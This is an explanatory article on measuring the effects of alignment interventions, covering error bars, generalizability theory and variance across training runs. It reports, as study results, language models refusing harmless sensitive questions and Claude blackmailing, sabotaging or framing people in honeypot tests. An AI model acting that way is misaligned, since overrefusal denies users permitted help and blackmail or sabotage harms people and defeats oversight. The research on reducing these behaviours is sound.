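# Which sources of variance matter when judging alignment interventions

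## How the effect of an alignment intervention is measured and reported

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A researcher changes a model's training data, training procedure, inputs or internal activity at run time, then checks whether the model behaves better. Such a change is an alignment intervention. Its effect is the difference in average score between the experiment's two arms, the models that got the intervention and the models that did not.

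The measured effect would have been somewhat different if the researchers had written other test questions or trained the model again. Published studies usually report an error bar, but it usually covers only the variation from test questions. Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, handles the other sources of variation too by dividing the total variance among all the sources.

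### One intervention from start to finish

Language models often refuse sensitive questions asked for harmless reasons. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these refusals by training models on improved versions of their own answers. They took 939 prompts from DoNotAnswer, a benchmark of requests that a responsible model should not comply with, and 3,267 English prompts from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark.

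The model first answers each original prompt. Following written guidelines on when a risk of harm justifies withholding information, it then rewrites the prompt to be safer and uses the new prompt to revise its answer. The researchers keep a revised answer for training only if a second model, Gemma-4-31B, rates it more helpful than the first answer.

Manoranjan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a small set of examples. They used four fifths of the prompts for this and held back the rest for testing. They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

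The held-back prompts are the items. The fine-tuned model answers each one, and the judge compares that answer with the original model's and picks the more helpful one or declares a tie. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the fine-tuned version won 89.7% of the comparisons and lost 9.1%. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the average is 0.806, or 80.6 points. This average is already an effect, because each item compares the fine-tuned model with the control arm, which is the original model.

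In other studies, the judge scores each arm separately, and the effect is the difference between the scores. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved in 22% of cases. After training on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which the assistant resists similar temptations, the rate was 15%, an effect of 7 percentage points. The researchers then regenerated the assistant's answers with an extra instruction to weigh ethical considerations, and removed the instruction before training. Training on the answers produced with the best wording of that instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

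Nearly every step in measuring and reporting an intervention's effect involves a choice that could have been made differently. Some choices are random, meaning a random number generator makes them. Others are arbitrary, meaning a person makes them and another competent person might have chosen differently. In the SHARD study, these choices include the following.

| Step | Choice | Kind |
|---|---|---|
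| Base model | Which existing models to fine-tune (seven, from four families) | Arbitrary |
| Writing the training data | The wording of the guidelines, and the model that drafted part of them | Arbitrary |
| Writing the training data | The particular answers that the model happened to produce | Random |
| Filtering the training data | The judge and the wording of its instructions | Arbitrary |
| Splitting the prompts | Which prompts go into training and which into the test | Random |
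| Fine-tuning | The adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples | Random |
| Testing | Which prompts the benchmarks contain, and the standing instructions that accompany them | Arbitrary |
| Testing | The one answer that the model gives to each item | Random |
| Scoring | The judge and the wording of its instructions | Arbitrary |

Some of these choices matter a great deal and others hardly at all, and it is difficult to guess in advance which. Kutasov and colleagues used a series of generating and rewriting steps to build a second dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Training on it reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. The rate was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrites the final answers, and 2% when they left out the step in which it rewrites the users' questions. They describe the 2% result as "within error bars", but how strongly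 it suggests that rewriting the questions makes little difference depends on which of the choices the error bars account for.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 400 items and the judge marks 80 answers as bad. Each bad answer scores 1 and each acceptable answer scores 0, so the average score is 0.20, which is a bad-answer rate of 20%.

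The standard deviation measures how far individual scores lie from their average. For yes/no scores with average p, it is √(p(1 − p)), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. It hardly changes as the number of items grows.

The standard error measures how much the average would typically change with a new set of 400 items. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, which here is 0.4 / √400 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error.

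A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from 16.1% to 23.9%. If many researchers each drew 400 items from the same source and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

An estimated effect needs a standard error that accounts for the uncertainty in both arms' averages. Suppose the control arm gives bad answers on 30% of the items, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and the treated arm does so on 20%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The effect is a reduction of 10 points. If each arm had its own items, the standard error of the effect would be √(2.0² + 2.3²), or about 3.0 points. Usually both arms answer the same items, and items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Subtracting the scores item by item cancels this shared difficulty. If the two arms' scores have a correlation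 of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 5.8 to 14.2 points.

Papers often print a number after a ± sign without making clear which of these quantities it is. *DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, reproduces a checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and name the factors of variability behind it, such as the train/test split or the initialization. The second requirement is harder to satisfy, since an error bar can be arithmetically correct and still leave out the variation from most of the choices in the table.

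### What an error bar over items covers

Computing standard errors over items is a fairly recent practice. When Miller (2024) argued for it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in late 2024, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold and often did no statistical test. Miller proposed treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The goal is then to estimate the model's average score over that population, and the ordinary formula for the standard error applies.

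Miller also adjusted the standard error for groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text, because they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For comparisons between two models, Miller recommended the item-by-item subtraction described above. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the same work, put the correlation between leading models' scores at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests, so subtraction makes the comparison substantially more precise without requiring more data.

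Miller also separated two parts of the score on an item: the model's average score on it over endless repetitions, and a random remainder that changes from one answer to the next. If the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per item reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers, not the variance that comes from the choice of items. In an example where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Under plausible assumptions, Miller's formula for planning a study shows that an evaluation needs about 1,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

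Official guidance has since moved in the same direction. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for benchmark evaluations, which recommend confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent methods as "only beginning to emerge".

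The interval supports the prediction that the result would probably be similar if someone wrote new items of the same kind and gave them to the same checkpoints, meaning the same sets of trained weights. It does not support that prediction for other kinds of items or other checkpoints.

"Of the same kind" refers to the imagined population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The simple standard error is right for the wider universe but too large for the fixed benchmark, which has no uncertainty from sampling questions. It doesn't cover questions of a different kind in either case, so an interval from single-turn requests for dangerous information doesn't show how the model will act as an agent with access to email.

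Readers more easily miss the condition "the same checkpoints". Miller's variance formula has no term for training, because Miller set out to compare given models. If a second training run shifts the model's behaviour, it can shift the scores on all items together, and adding items does not average out that shift. With 100,000 items instead of 400, the standard error in the example above would drop from 2 points to about 0.13, but that precision would apply only to one checkpoint.

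Some recent papers state which sources of variance their intervals cover. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), which studies fine-tuning for mathematics rather than alignment, describes its intervals as conditional on the trained checkpoints and reports the differences between training seeds separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes both the variance between training runs and the variance between test questions in one analysis, which subtracts one trained model from another. This required training at least some of its models more than once.

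### When retraining costs too much

Retraining uses the most compute in most intervention studies. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the SHARD study, Manoranjan and colleagues report that fine-tuning took 19.4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), producing the test answers took 0.2, and judging them took 0.7. They could have repeated the test about twenty times with the compute needed for one more training run.

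The fine-tuning used a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, in which a program randomly resamples the test prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the same adapter's win rate each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the interval for the win rate is 88.2% to 93.3%, excluding ties.

Manoranjan and colleagues write that retraining every model from several seeds exceeded their computing budget, so they ran a less compute-intensive check on two of the seven models. For each, they kept the trained adapter fixed, had the model answer the same 50 prompts five times, and had the judge compare each set of answers with the same original responses. Llama-3.1-8B won 89.4% of the comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the five repetitions and a range from 85.7% to 95.9%. Phi-4,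 a Microsoft model, averaged 70.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points and a range from 66.0% to 75.5%.

Even in the worst repetition, both models do far better than their original versions, so luck in sampling answers cannot account for the improvement on these prompts. Part of the spread comes from the small sample. On 500 similar prompts, the same randomness per answer would produce a standard deviation of a little over 1 point for Llama. But the five repetitions share one adapter, one generated dataset and one judge, and the researchers say that the check does not replace retraining. The uncertainty this leaves will vary from study to study. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains models to solve hard problems and is not about alignment, the variation between training runs was roughly fifty times the variation between repeated answers from one checkpoint.

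The SHARD results suggest that win rates can shift for reasons other than random variation in the sampled answers. Manoranjan and colleagues also tested their procedure without fine-tuning, by having the model rewrite prompts and answers at inference time. In their main results, Qwen3.5-9B wins 63.3% of comparisons on DoNotAnswer. In the experiment that removes components one at a time, the complete procedure wins 48.5%, apparently with the same model and benchmark. Random variation in the answers to 939 prompts should change a win rate by only a point or two. Most of the gap comes from ties, which make up 25% of comparisons in the first evaluation and 44% in the second, so either the answers or the judging probably changed between them. Wins far outnumber losses in both, so both indicate that the procedure helps, but they differ on how much. Judging any reported effect therefore requires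 knowing which of the choices behind it, from the wording of the guidelines to the training seed and the judge, would change the conclusion if the researchers made them again.

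## Generalizability theory applied to the effect of an intervention

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to improve how educational researchers judged the reliability of tests. The older approach, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error. If a pupil's scores are unstable, researchers cannot tell from that error whether more questions or more examiners would help. Generalizability theory splits the error by source using analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a dataset among the factors behind it.

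### Pupils, tasks and raters

In the usual case, each pupil completes several tasks and several raters score the results. The pupils are the objects of measurement, and the tasks and raters are facets, or sources of variation in the measurement. Two facets are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when every rater scores every task. Raters are nested within tasks if each task has its own raters.

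In a fully crossed design, any single score equals the overall average plus seven deviations: one each for the pupil, the task and the rater, three for the interactions between pairs of these, and a remainder. The variance of each deviation is a variance component. The table below gives two sets of components. The first comes from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module about an imaginary researcher who measures pupils' writing. The second, in Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, comes from a real science assessment in California in 1989–90, in which three raters scored each pupil from 0 to 4 on five practical tasks.

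| Component | What makes it large | Writing (imaginary) | Science (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Some pupils are better than others | 0.25 | 0.298 |
| Tasks | Some tasks are harder than others | 0.06 | 0.092 |
| Raters | Some raters are stricter than others | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Pupil × task | Different pupils do well on different tasks | 0.15 | 0.493 |
| Pupil × rater | Raters rank the pupils differently | 0.04 | 0.000 |
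| Task × rater | Raters rank the tasks' difficulty differently | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| Remainder | The three-way interaction and everything unrecorded | 0.12 | 0.148 |

A G study (G for generalizability) estimates these components. A D study (D for decision) then uses them to predict the error of other designs, including untried ones, by dividing each component by the number of levels that the design averages over. With three tasks and two raters, the pupil × task component in the writing example falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the remainder falls from 0.12 to 0.02 because each pupil now has six scores.

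Which components count as error depends on the decision. A relative decision ranks the pupils. A hard task lowers everyone's score equally and doesn't change their ranking, so only the components that involve pupils and something else count as error. In the writing example they add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. An absolute decision compares each pupil with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, so differences in task difficulty and rater strictness also count as error, and the error variance is 0.12. The generalizability coefficient, used for relative decisions, is the pupils' variance divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance, here 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. The corresponding index for absolute decisions is 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68.

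Both figures assume that the facets are random, meaning that the three tasks and two raters are a sample of many possible ones. A second researcher in Brennan's module would use the same three tasks every time. The task facet is then fixed, so a pupil's particular strength on those tasks becomes part of what the test measures. This raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data, but the researcher can no longer generalize to other tasks. A third researcher treats both facets as random but assigns two different raters to each task. This nested design gives 0.76, slightly better than the crossed design, because it averages over six raters instead of two.

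In the California data, almost half of the variance comes from the pupil × task interaction and hardly any from the raters. Five tasks and three raters give coefficients of 0.73 and 0.70. Ten tasks and one rater raise them to 0.82 and 0.80, with ten scorings per pupil instead of fifteen.

Those data also show how agreement between raters can mislead. If two raters score the same single task, Brennan's formula implies a correlation between them of about 0.84, because both scores reflect the pupil's luck with that task. But the coefficient for generalizing from one task and one rater to all tasks and raters is only about 0.32. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, makes the same point about asking one model for the same ratings repeatedly. The quirks of that model and prompt recur each time, so consistent ratings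 support conclusions only about that model and prompt.

### The variance of a difference between arms

An intervention study estimates the difference between two arms. A coefficient that compares the spread among pupils in a population with the error is of little use here, since there are only two arms and nobody wants to generalize to others. The variance components are still useful because they determine the standard error of the difference.

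If two pupils complete the same tasks and the same raters score their work, subtracting one pupil's average from the other's removes the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the raters. The interactions of pupils with tasks and raters remain, so the error variance of the difference is twice the relative error variance. Similarly, the difficulty of items and prompts cancels when both arms of a study share them. The interaction between item and intervention, which is the amount by which the effect on an item differs from the average effect, remains.

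The comparison with pupils fails for training because a pupil is one person, while a trained arm is a procedure that could have produced many different models. Each training run belongs to only one arm, so chance variation between runs does not cancel out when the arms are compared.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make the same distinction for psychology in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. If each participant takes part in both conditions, the standard error includes differences in how participants respond to the condition, plus residual noise, but not differences in their average scores. If each participant takes part in only one condition, it includes all three. One of their examples compares a new therapy for depression with the standard one. If each therapist gives only one of the therapies, a few gifted therapists in one arm can make its therapy look better, however many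 patients they treat. Training runs play the same role as therapists in this example. Judd and colleagues warn that leaving out such a second random factor seriously inflates the false positive rate.

To derive the variance, suppose that researchers fine-tune models in both arms, on examples of good behaviour in the treated arm and on neutral examples in the control arm. The score of a single answer is then a sum:

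score = arm average + item + prompt + (arm × item) + (arm × prompt) + dataset + run + answer

The dataset term is the shift that comes from the particular dataset draw, the run term is the further shift from the particular training run, and the answer term is the luck of one sampled answer. Subtracting the control arm's average from the treated arm's removes the item and prompt terms. Five sources of variance are left:

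- D, the variance between dataset draws within an arm
- R, the variance between training runs on the same dataset
- P, the variance of the effect across prompts
- I, the variance of the effect across items
- A, the variance between single answers to the same item

If each arm has d datasets with r training runs on each, and every resulting model answers n items under q prompts, k times each, then

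variance of the effect = 2D/d + 2R/(dr) + P/q + I/n + 2A/(drqnk)

The factor of 2 appears because the two arms have separate datasets, runs and answers, and subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances. P and I have no such factor because they already describe the difference between the arms.

The same rule applies to other facets. If a judge scores both arms, the judge's leniency cancels out, but a preference for the style that the intervention produces does not, so the variance of the effect across judges needs its own term. The formula also leaves out some interactions, such as the one between training runs and items, where one run does unusually well on particular items. With one answer per item, that variation can't be separated from random variation between answers to the same item, and it becomes part of A.

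Testing the same models more thoroughly reduces the last three terms and leaves D and R untouched.

### A worked example

This example uses invented standard deviations, in percentage points. Within an arm, scores vary by 3 between dataset draws, by 4 between training runs and by 45 between single answers. The effect varies by 5 across prompts and by 40 across items. The table shows the formula's results for three designs. In the third, each arm has four datasets with one training run on each, and each resulting model answers all 400 items under all four prompts.

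| Source of variance | 1 dataset, 1 run, 1 prompt, 400 items | The same with 4,000 items | 4 datasets, 4 prompts, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset draws (2 × 3²) | 18 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Training runs (2 × 4²) | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Effect across prompts (5²) | 25 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Effect across items (40²) | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Single answers (2 × 45²) | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total variance | 89.1 | 76.4 | 23.4 |
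| Full standard error | 9.4 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Standard error over items only | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The last row is the usual standard error, computed by subtracting the arms' scores item by item. It reflects variation across items and chance variation in the answers. In the first design it is 3.8 points, so an observed effect of 10 points would look clearly different from zero. But the full standard error is 9.4 points, so an observed effect of that size would not be unusual even if the intervention did nothing.

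Using ten times as many items reduces the full standard error by less than a point, but it reduces the item-only standard error to 1.2, which makes the result look much more certain. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval based on the item-only standard error contains the true average effect about 56% of the time in the first design and about 21% of the time in the second.

Messing (2026) found the same pattern in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which applies generalizability theory to language-model evaluations. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew. In two other applications, one of them to safety ratings, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than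 the corrected ones. By comparison, the item-only figure in the first invented design is 60% too small. Messing took the tested models as given, so the corrections add variance from choices such as the judge and the prompt, but not from training, which would increase the uncertainty further.

With one training run per arm, no analysis of the scores can distinguish an effect of the intervention from chance variation between training runs. The researcher would have to take values for D and R from other studies or train more models.

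The third design roughly halves the standard error, but it requires eight training runs instead of two and 12,800 answers instead of 800. About 80% of the remaining variance comes from datasets, runs and prompts. With only one run per dataset, D can't be separated from R, but the standard error depends only on their sum, which can be estimated directly from the variation among the four models in each arm.

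Many studies, including *SHARD*, use the original model as the control arm. That model doesn't change when the researchers repeat their fine-tuning, so D and R enter the formula once instead of twice. In the first design, the variance falls from 89.1 to 64.1 and the standard error to 8.0. However, the difference between the arms then includes any effects that fine-tuning would have had regardless of the data.

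### Estimating the components

The oldest method uses analysis of variance. Suppose that four training runs on one dataset produce models that score 30%, 33%, 37% and 40% on the same 400 items. The variance of these four averages is 19.3. Some of it comes from chance variation in the answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 45 points, an average of 400 has a variance of 45² / 400, or 5.1. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 14.3 for the training runs, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The same reasoning extends to designs with more facets. The researcher computes how much the averages vary at each level, expresses the expected variation in terms of the unknown components, and solves for them.

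The subtraction can give a negative number. If the four models had scored 34%, 35%, 35% and 36%, the variance of the averages would be 0.7, and the estimate for training runs would be −4.4. Variances cannot be negative, so researchers usually replace such estimates with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a G study of automated essay scoring, does this. In an intervention study this can be risky, because a zero removes variation between training runs from the standard error. If the true standard deviation between runs were 4 points, four runs of this kind would still give a negative estimate about 13% of the time.

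Every method has trouble estimating a variance from a factor with few levels. Suppose the standard deviation among four training runs is 4 points and random variation in the answers is negligible. If run scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 15 points. With ten runs and the same observed standard deviation, it is 2.8 to 7.3 points. Adding items to each run wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

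*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a G study of five language models on four benchmarks, each under four scaffolds, the surrounding programs that manage a model's instructions and tools. The generalizability coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the benchmarks' ranking of models could be worthless or quite dependable.

An analysis can also let the wrong quantity vary. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well six models keep track of where information came from, and one of its checks treats the models as a random sample of a larger population. The effect of the memory condition remains in this check, though the paper acknowledges that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between models. However, the check allows only the models' average levels to differ. It assumes that the effect is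 the same size in every model, but variance in that size is what matters for a claim that the effect would appear in other models too.

#### Restricted maximum likelihood

Most researchers now estimate variance components with mixed models, which combine fixed effects, such as the difference between the arms, with random effects, such as the shift from each training run. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances because it doesn't account for error in the estimated averages. With four training runs and no other complications, the estimate is a quarter too small on average. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this.

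REML handles unequal numbers of observations and missing scores more easily than the analysis of variance does. It normally keeps variance estimates from going below zero, but with few training runs, the estimate of their variance is often exactly zero. Messing used REML, through the lme4 software, and treated items and prompt wordings as random. The judges and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of answers) were treated as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot study to find out which components are large before committing the main budget.

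#### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis gives each unknown quantity, including each variance component, a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. It starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it. The model is hierarchical if it also describes how groups of observations relate, for example by assuming that the training runs within an arm come from a common distribution. This pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average, an effect called partial pooling.

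*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, aimed partly at evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. The average over all items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. This is sensible if coding and reasoning stand for a wider range of skills, since thousands of items cannot make up for having sampled only two domains. Similarly, thousands of items per training run would not make up for having only two runs.

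The main advantage of a Bayesian fit is that uncertainty about the variance components carries over into the interval for the intervention's effect, so we would not conclude from four similar training runs that training runs never differ. The main disadvantage is that, with so few runs, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a prior at least makes assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. A sensible check is to fit the model in more than one way. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which studies the errors that different language models share, reports a Bayesian analysis and a REML fit that rank the components in the same order and give comparable estimates. Such agreement is reassuring about the method, but both fits would be less reliable if the study had sampled too few levels.

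#### Yes/no scores

Many alignment evaluations record only whether an answer is acceptable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains why one such answer per item is not enough to separate the variance components. If a model fails an item it was expected to pass, either it is unusually weak on that item or it failed by chance, and only repeated answers can show which. This distinction often does not matter for the standard error of an average, because both kinds of variation contribute less as the number of items grows. It matters in a D study used to decide whether to add more items or collect more answers per item.

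Yes/no scores also affect what an interaction means. Generalized linear mixed models usually work with the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a bad answer. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds by 1 on every item. An item with a 50% rate of bad answers falls to 27%, and one with a 5% rate falls to 1.9%. The effect is identical across items in log-odds but is 23 percentage points on the first item and 3 on the second. The researcher therefore cannot use a component estimated in log-odds directly in a formula in percentage points, and has to convert the model's predictions for each arm back into rates and subtract those.

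In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied statistical models of this type to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals were often narrower than those from simple averages, but relied on stronger assumptions about the data. The statistical models could also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on problems about the validity of arguments. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. The table problems would therefore benefit more from extra questions, and the argument problems more from repeated answers.

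### Mixed models applied to training runs

Several years before this work on evaluations, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) applied mixed models to scores from repeated training in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*. They took the term "inferential reproducibility" from work on scientific method, where it means reaching similar conclusions from an independent replication or a reanalysis. They contrasted it with the common practice of fixing every source of randomness so that others can duplicate a training result exactly. Exact duplication confirms the result for one training configuration and one test set, but gives no reason to expect the same result with other configurations or test sets.

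Their main example is a fine-tuning method for summarizing news articles, which its inventors had compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same language model, BART. The published scores were the best of ten training runs. Hagmann and colleagues retrained the model with the new method in 30 configurations, which combined five training seeds, three strengths of a penalty on changes to the model, and two types of random noise. They repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with 18 seeds. The scores measure word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

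A comparison of the best model from each side confirmed that the new method was ahead, by 44.41 to 44.09, but across all the configurations it was behind, by 42.21 to 44.15. Differences between the summaries accounted for 55.8% of the variance in the new method's scores, the strength of the penalty for 15.0%, the training seed for 0.7% and the type of noise for 0.3%, with a residual of 27.1%. These components pointed to the strength of the penalty as the cause. The method was meant to make fine-tuning more stable, but its success depended on setting that parameter well.

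Hagmann and colleagues call the contribution of the seeds negligible, which is true of its share of the variance of single summaries. On the scale of the scores, however, the seeds have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than three times the 0.32-point lead in the comparison between the best models. Differences between summaries average out over a test set of thousands, while a seed shifts the model's whole average. The effect of a variance component depends on both its size and the number of levels that a study averages over, so a table of percentages can't show on its own which sources are safe to ignore.

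Their reliability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the summaries, which are the objects of measurement in this analysis. A test set with a wide mix of easy and hard articles would raise it, but those differences in difficulty cancel when two training methods are compared on the same articles. A high coefficient also would not show that the better method would stay ahead after retraining.

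Hagmann and colleagues test whether the two methods differ significantly by comparing a mixed model that gives both the same average with one that allows their averages to differ. The equations for these models include a random effect for each test sentence but none for each training run. Scores from the same run therefore count as independent evidence about the method, so the reported p-values, which are below 0.0001, are probably too small.

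Whether the new method does worse on average depends on how one treats the strength of the penalty. The variance component for strength corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the three strengths are a sample of those a user might choose, an average over them has a standard error of about 2.9 points from this source alone, and the deficit of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. If the claim concerns only those three strengths, this uncertainty disappears, and the deficit is several times larger than variation between seeds would be likely to produce.

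## Which variation counts as error: claims about one model and claims about a method

The verdict on the summarization method depended on whether to treat the tested levels as standing for others, and the same choice arises for every facet in an alignment study. A source of variance counts as error only if the claim extends beyond the levels that the researchers tested.

In generalizability theory, the researcher decides how far a claim extends by defining a universe of generalization, the set of measurements that would have served the purpose equally well. The data can't determine this set. In Brennan's module on pupils' writing, one researcher might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another wants to know how high school teachers would rate the essays. The first researcher's error estimate is sound but of little use to the second. If a researcher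 treats every facet as fixed, the error is zero by definition. Brennan points out that no measurement is that precise, so at least one facet has to vary.

### Three claims from one experiment

The invented study described earlier has one dataset, one training run and one prompt in each arm, and both models answer 400 items. In this example, the treated model's rate of bad answers is 10 percentage points lower than the control model's.

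If the researchers claim only that one checkpoint behaves better than another, both models are treated as fixed. If a lucky training run made the treated model unusually good, the improvement is a lasting property of that model and belongs in the comparison. The test items are usually still treated as random, because the researchers aren't interested in those 400 questions in particular.

Researchers might instead claim that the method improves behaviour when someone applies it again to the same base model. That would involve a new training run and usually a newly generated dataset, so runs and datasets are treated as random factors, and the effect of a lucky run counts as error.

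The broadest claim is that the method improves models generally. For this claim, the base model is also random, so the variance formula needs another term for how much the effect differs between base models. The last row of the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 6 points for the effect across base models.

| Claim | Random facets | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint is better on these items, under this prompt | Answers | 3.2 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
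| This checkpoint is better on items of this kind, under this prompt | Answers, items | 3.8 | 2.6 to 17.4 |
| This checkpoint is better on items and under prompts of this kind | Answers, items, prompts | 6.3 | −2.3 to 22.3 |
| The method improves this base model | Answers, items, prompts, runs, datasets | 9.4 | −8.5 to 28.5 |
| The method improves models generally | All of these and base models | 11.2 | −11.9 to 31.9 |

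Every row uses the same data and the same estimate of 10 points. They are fairly good evidence that one model is better than the other under the prompt tested, but weak evidence that the method works.

If the researchers publish both datasets and other teams will train on those same examples, datasets are fixed and the standard error for the method is 8.4 instead of 9.4. If a developer will always use the tested prompt but will generate new data, the prompt is fixed instead and the standard error is 8.0.

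A claim about a method also depends on what counts as the same method. In *SHARD*, the models revised their answers according to written guidelines. If the method is training with those exact guidelines, their wording is fixed. If it is the general idea of training a model on its own revised answers, the guidelines are one of many possible sets, and results from a single set can't show how much the wording matters.

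A broad claim about a method can be easier to support than a narrow claim about one model. When a study trains one model from each of seven base models, the spread among the seven effects already includes chance variation between training runs. The study can therefore give a usable standard error for the average effect on similar models, even though it can't separate the method's effect on any one model from chance.

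### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued for decades about researchers who make the broad claim but compute the narrow error. The best-known case comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Suppose 50 people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that treats only the people as random shows whether the difference would probably recur with 50 other people. But if the 20 nouns are unusually familiar, the difference will recur however many people are tested, and may vanish with other nouns.

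Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised psycholinguists for treating their words as fixed while drawing conclusions about language. Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the same mistake in other parts of psychology. The argument applies to any facet:

1. The researchers tested some levels of a facet, such as words or training runs, out of many that they could have tested.
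2. The levels differ in ways that shift the comparison between the arms.
3. The researchers' claim covers levels that they did not test.
4. A standard error that treats the facet as fixed leaves out the differences between levels.

If all four are true, the standard error is too small for the claim, and the evidence looks stronger than it is, by an amount that depends on the size of the differences between levels. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation across only people or only words gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. In the invented alignment study, judging the method by the item-only standard error gives a false positive rate of 44%, almost nine times the nominal 5%.

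Clark's remedy was a statistic called min F′. An F statistic for two conditions is roughly the squared effect divided by its error variance. If F₁ is the statistic with people as the random facet and F₂ the one with words, then

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is the squared effect divided by the sum of the two error variances. If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each is significant on its own, since the threshold is about 4. But min F′ is only 3, so the effect could easily be due to the particular combination of people and words. Both error variances contain the same leftover noise, which the sum counts twice. Forster and Dickinson found the test very conservative when the words differ little from one another or the people respond similarly to the treatment. Mixed models avoid the double counting and have largely replaced min F′.

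### Replies to Clark

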